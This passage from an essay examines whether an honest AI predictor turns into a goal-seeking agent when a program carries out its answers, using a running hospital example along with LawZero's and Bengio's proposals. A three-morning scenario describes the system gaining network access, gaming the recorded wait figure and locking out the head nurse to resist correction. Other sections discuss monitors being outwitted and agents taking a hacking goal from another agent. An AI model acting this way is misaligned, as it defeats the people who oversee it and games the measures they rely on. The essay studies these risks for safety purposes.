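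That leaves accidental connections. To predict what a chess player or a hospital manager will do, a network probably needs something inside it that can plan. Training may therefore favour networks that can plan, and these may be dangerous more often than other networks with the same loss. The paper includes a term for such effects and gives reasons, but no proof, to expect that it grows only with the number of errors that have to fit together. That number is tiny compared with the number of possible questions.

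It also warns that the rarity can disappear if training penalizes the harmful errors only lightly. If a predictor's errors are spread evenly over a billion independent questions, 10,000 of which matter for some harm, the chance that a tenth of its total error falls on those 10,000 is less than e to the power −400 million. But networks do worst on questions that training rarely covers, and these are likely to include questions about unprecedented harms. The paper therefore requires training to give real weight to questions about harm.

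Experiments could at least test the bound. The paper suggests training many networks, grouping them by loss, and having people search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would do little to confirm it, because any practical search would miss networks that make up only one in a million. Researchers could also check whether anything training responds to, such as the size of a network's updates, predicts which networks are dangerous.

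Even a sound bound would not protect the manager from the Northgate adviser, because the theorem covers only departures from the ideal predictor, which draws the right conclusions from the data it has. If most of the evidence on hospital equipment came from hospitals that reported only their successes with Northgate, and nothing in the data revealed this, the ideal predictor would lean towards Northgate too.

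## When the answers are carried out

An oracle with no hidden aims can still end up as part of an agent, if something carries out its answers. The hospital's morning program, which consults the oracle every day and makes whatever change it recommends, needs only a short loop:

1. Describe the situation and the goal.
2. Ask "What should I do next?"
3. Carry out the answer.
4. Add the answer and its result to the description, and go back to step 2.

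*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an agent's run in much the same way. The run starts with a context containing only the input. At each step, a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, picks the next action based on the current context, until it chooses to halt. The policy is unsafe on that input if the agent requests a forbidden machine in any context the run reaches. Under this definition, a policy whose first answer is harmless can still be unsafe, because the agent may request a forbidden machine at a later step.

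### Three mornings at the hospital

Suppose a technician types "get the recorded wait below an hour" into the program's settings and gives the program an account on the hospital's network. Each morning the oracle correctly works out which available step is most likely to achieve that goal.

| Morning | New in the query | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recorded wait is 95 minutes, and the account can't change the recording software | Ask the IT desk for access to the recording software | The IT desk grants it |
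| 2 | The account has access | Start the clock when a nurse first speaks to the patient | The recorded wait falls to 45 minutes |
| 3 | The head nurse has changed the clock back, and the recorded wait is 95 again | Change it again, and let only this account alter the setting | The recorded wait falls to 45, and the head nurse can't change it |

By the third morning, the oracle has only answered three questions, but the hospital has a system that gains new access and resists correction.

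The goal, the record and the means of acting all persist overnight outside the oracle, so replacing it with an equally accurate one would change nothing. The goal is in the settings file, the record is in a log that the program sends with every query, and the means of acting is the account. If the technician erased the log, the program would still move the clock whenever the head nurse moved it back, but the oracle would have no basis for suggesting locking her out. If the IT desk closed the account, the advice would have no effect.

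This is the feedback that Bengio and colleagues warned could turn their Scientist AI into an agent. The Scientist AI would keep no memory between queries, but the log serves as an external memory. Of the three components of agency that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the oracle provides intelligence, and the program provides the goal and the affordances.

### A calculator inside a maximiser

A calculator doesn't start maximising profits when a profit-maximising company uses it for its accounts. Likewise, the oracle doesn't acquire a goal just because the morning program has one. But a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone always plays its top-graded move, even though nothing inside the program has changed.

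This argument about the oracle is sound, but the head nurse has to deal with the whole system, so it makes no difference to her that the oracle had no preferences when it suggested locking her out.

The step from predicting to acting is also small mathematically. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a view from theoretical neuroscience that treats an agent as an active predictor. On this view, a goal can be written as a probability distribution over outcomes, and updating beliefs and choosing actions both amount to minimising quantities built from surprise. Suppose the settings file gives a 99 per cent probability to a recorded wait below an hour. The program could compare that with the outcomes the oracle expects from each change, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence is 0.07 for the later clock, 3.4 for the nurses and 4.4 for the second desk,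 so the program picks the clock, even though the oracle supplied only the expected outcomes.

The comparison with a calculator fails if the loop changes the oracle. If the technicians retrain the oracle according to whether its advice lowered the recorded wait, it can acquire the goal that was previously only in the settings file. LawZero's consequence invariance rule forbids this kind of retraining. In the *Safety from Honesty* version of the rule, a later training run may use the results of past answers only as ordinary observations, and those results may not count for or against the predictor that gave the answers.

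The oracle might also retain information between queries that the log doesn't show. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) describes this possibility precisely. An ordinary "stationary" oracle draws its response from the same distribution every time it receives the same query. An agentic oracle's response can also depend on a hidden state, which may change from call to call, and on an environment such as a set of files. If only one hidden state is possible, and nothing else affects the oracle except through the query, it behaves like a stationary oracle. The technician could test for retained information by sending the third morning's query many times to both the oracle in use and a fresh copy. If the answers differ systematically, something has persisted outside the log. If they don't, the oracle may still have retained something that would affect its answers to other queries.

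Wang calls an oracle agentic if it has access to an environment or if it can pursue a goal on its own, breaking the goal into smaller queries and revising its plan. The goal can come from the query. This definition is wider than the one used for agents so far, because an oracle that only looks things up in a live database would count as agentic even if it favoured no outcome.

Goal-seeking can also arise when a human carries out the answers. A manager who acts on every answer is doing the program's job by hand, and she and the oracle together select actions by their outcomes. They pursue her goal if she states one. But if she asks only "What should I do next?" and always obeys, the oracle ranks outcomes by whatever standard it has acquired, and the pair may pursue a goal that nobody chose.

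### Acting on predicted approval

In 2014, Christiano proposed using the same construction deliberately, under the name "approval-directed agents". For each possible action, the system predicts how highly its overseer would rate that action if she considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

At the hospital, the technician would replace the line about the recorded wait with "do what the manager would rate highest". Suppose the manager, after thinking it over, would give the second desk 8 out of 10, the nurses 7, the later clock 2, and locking out the head nurse 0. The program would recommend the desk. Nobody has to write down everything she cares about, and a mistake is easier to correct. A program with a fixed target has a reason to stop people from changing it, but an approval-directed program won't resist changes if it predicts that she would dislike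 such resistance.

But the program's actions are only as good as her judgement. In chess, an approval-directed system would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, and those moves may lose. To address this, Christiano proposed letting the overseer use the AI's help when she judges, so that her judgement improves along with the system. Her approval could also be self-serving. If her bonus depends on the recorded wait, she may rate the clock highest even after long thought.

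A wrong prediction can lead to an action she would have rejected. If the action is reversible, her reaction goes into the log, and the next prediction should be better. But rare errors become common when the program considers many actions. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions each morning, of which she would find ten unacceptable, and each of those ten has a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly getting the highest predicted rating. The program will then take an unacceptable action on nearly 10 per cent of mornings. If its errors on one day are independent of its errors on the next, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one such action within a month.

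The rating also has to be the one she would give if she fully understood the action. If the builders reward the system for the approval it actually receives, it will have a reason to produce persuasive plans.

### LawZero's plan for an agent

On 16 April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an honest predictor could be made into a capable agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The software around the predictor would query it for the probability that each action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Those probabilities are enough to define a policy. Wiblin pointed out that critics had objected to the Scientist AI because the oracle seemed too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that the aim was to make the same conversion while keeping the safety properties.

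He saw the main danger in training the policy separately from the guardrail that checks its actions. A policy much smarter than its guardrail might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. He proposed two defences:

- The predictor gives a confidence interval with each probability, and the system rejects actions for which the interval is too wide. If the hospital requires at least a 95 per cent chance of safety, it would accept a plan rated at 97 per cent, give or take 1, and reject one rated at 99 per cent, give or take 20.
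- One network does both jobs, and its builders train it so that the policy doesn't exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

According to Bengio, the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence intervals. It says that the agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random weights could reach only by extraordinary luck. Developers would have to train the system from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee. Bengio also mentioned adding noise during training as a condition. The guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse the agent or remove its guardrail. The agent would also need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford by itself.

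The published proof, in *Safety from Honesty*, covers only a single predictor, and the paper leaves safety cases for agents built on it to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which announced the paper in July 2026, describes agentic versions as current research. The claim about agents therefore rests for now on Bengio's description.

Extending the proof may be difficult. The argument for the predictor is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training doesn't encourage coordination. But a policy trained to reach goals coordinates its actions all the time. The argument would then have to show that the guardrail's errors don't coincide with the policy's plans, which the joint training is meant to achieve.

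Small risks can also add up in a loop, as *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges. Its harm screen checks one answer at a time. With the earlier example threshold of 1, the screen would pass an answer that raised the log-odds of some harm by 0.9. Ten such answers could raise them by 9, which would take the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 7.5 per cent. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details open. If the hospital divided a total log-odds increase of 1 evenly among a year of morning answers, each could raise the odds of harm by less than 0.3 per cent, and probably no one could estimate a risk that precisely.

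The screen also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice. That is reasonable when the manager asks for a forecast. But if the program has been running the nurses' rota for months, giving no answer on the first morning of a flu outbreak could be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty* accepts that an agent would need a cautious default action instead.

### Why people connect tools to the world

Gwern argues that agents will tend to replace tools because agents are better at getting things done and at learning. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking would take more than 33 hours, and a competitor who skipped it would finish much sooner.

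Wang's results suggest that cost also creates pressure to put memory inside the oracle. He compares the cost of using the two kinds of oracle in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and companies charge for. A stationary oracle has to receive the relevant part of the log again with every query. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the log, the program will have sent about 5 million tokens after 100 rounds, while an oracle that remembered earlier rounds would have needed only 100,000. Wang shows that an oracle with memory can do the same task equally well with fewer tokens. But it is harder to inspect, because the caller can't see its hidden state, whereas people can read the log.

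As described earlier, Armstrong argues that the best plan may involve building another AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same objection to LawZero's design. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The user would then create the agent by following good advice, even if nobody had connected the oracle to anything.

Gwern has been right so far about the direction of the market. Wang observes that many deployed systems pursue a goal given in the query while they inspect or change files, databases and software. In the April interview, Wiblin said AI companies were making an enormous effort to turn their models into proactive agents, and Bengio agreed that the world is demanding agents. LawZero's own plans now include an agent. Wiblin writes that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI was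 that it isn't an agent and the world wants agents.

The way companies built AI agents gives less support to the idea that a loop is enough to turn a model into an agent. Wiblin recalled that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page, and that they needed a lot of extra training to become useful at acting. Much of that training rewarded them for results. Most of the leading agents of late 2026 are therefore not just predictors connected to the world, so we can learn little from their behaviour about whether a pure predictor in a loop would stay free of goals.

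There is less evidence for Armstrong's argument. The nearest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. The case shows that the goal in a query need not come from a person. It isn't an example of a tool advising people to build an agent, because the programs involved were already agents. If the morning program passed some of its questions to other programs, the manager might never see the goals those programs were given.

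### What a person in the loop adds

Armstrong doubted that human approval would make a tool much safer, but approval can help a great deal with mistakes that people can recognise but can't undo. Wang studies actions that cause "goal loss", after which a previously reachable goal can't be reached unless the system can return to an earlier state. A simple example is deleting the only copy of a file that the task needs. At the hospital, if the goal were to find out which change shortens the actual wait, erasing the patients' arrival times would make the goal permanently unreachable.

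Suppose a task needs 20 successful steps. Each attempt at a step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, does nothing 28 per cent of the time, and causes goal loss 2 per cent of the time. The program can repeat the attempts that do nothing, so its chance of completing one step is 0.7/0.72, and its chance of completing all 20 is

(0.7/0.72)^20 ≈ 0.57.

Further queries can't raise this figure. If a person stops nine in ten of the actions that would cause goal loss, and the program then tries something else, the chance rises to 94 per cent. She can do this by checking only the steps that the hospital can't reverse, which reduces the burden of checking that Gwern's argument relies on.

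This protects the goal in the query, even if that goal is bad. If the program's goal is a low recorded wait, locking out the head nurse causes no goal loss. To prevent the lockout, the reviewer has to judge the plan by a standard other than the program's. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic system that proposes to install a software patch. Before anyone installs it, a predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other checks, partly independent of the predictor, supplement its assessment.

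The reviewer's refusals are useful only if they depend on what is in the plan. Suppose the manager reviews 250 recommendations in a year and one in 50 is harmful, which makes five. If she catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest, she will probably let through one harmful change or none, and the hospital will lose about 12 good ones. If she refuses 10 per cent at random because she is busy, four or five harmful changes will go ahead, and the hospital will lose about 25 good ones. If she approves everything, all five harmful changes will go ahead, and the hospital will in effect have the morning program again, with a delay. It will also have 250 approvals on file, which make it look as though somebody considered each change.

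Companies can replace a tired reviewer with another AI, but then they have to trust that AI. Bengio said in the interview that an agent may outwit a small model that monitors it, while a large monitor trained the same way as the agent may be just as dishonest. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which as far as he could tell was using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. He asked why the company would trust the model to monitor itself if it didn't trust the model in the first place. Both thought a predictor trained differently would be a better judge, even if it were less capable.

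The hospital can at least find out whether its human reviewer is still checking the plans. The technician could slip 20 plainly bad plans into the queue over a few months, with an arrangement to cancel any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves all 20, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that she catches fewer than 14 per cent of such plans.
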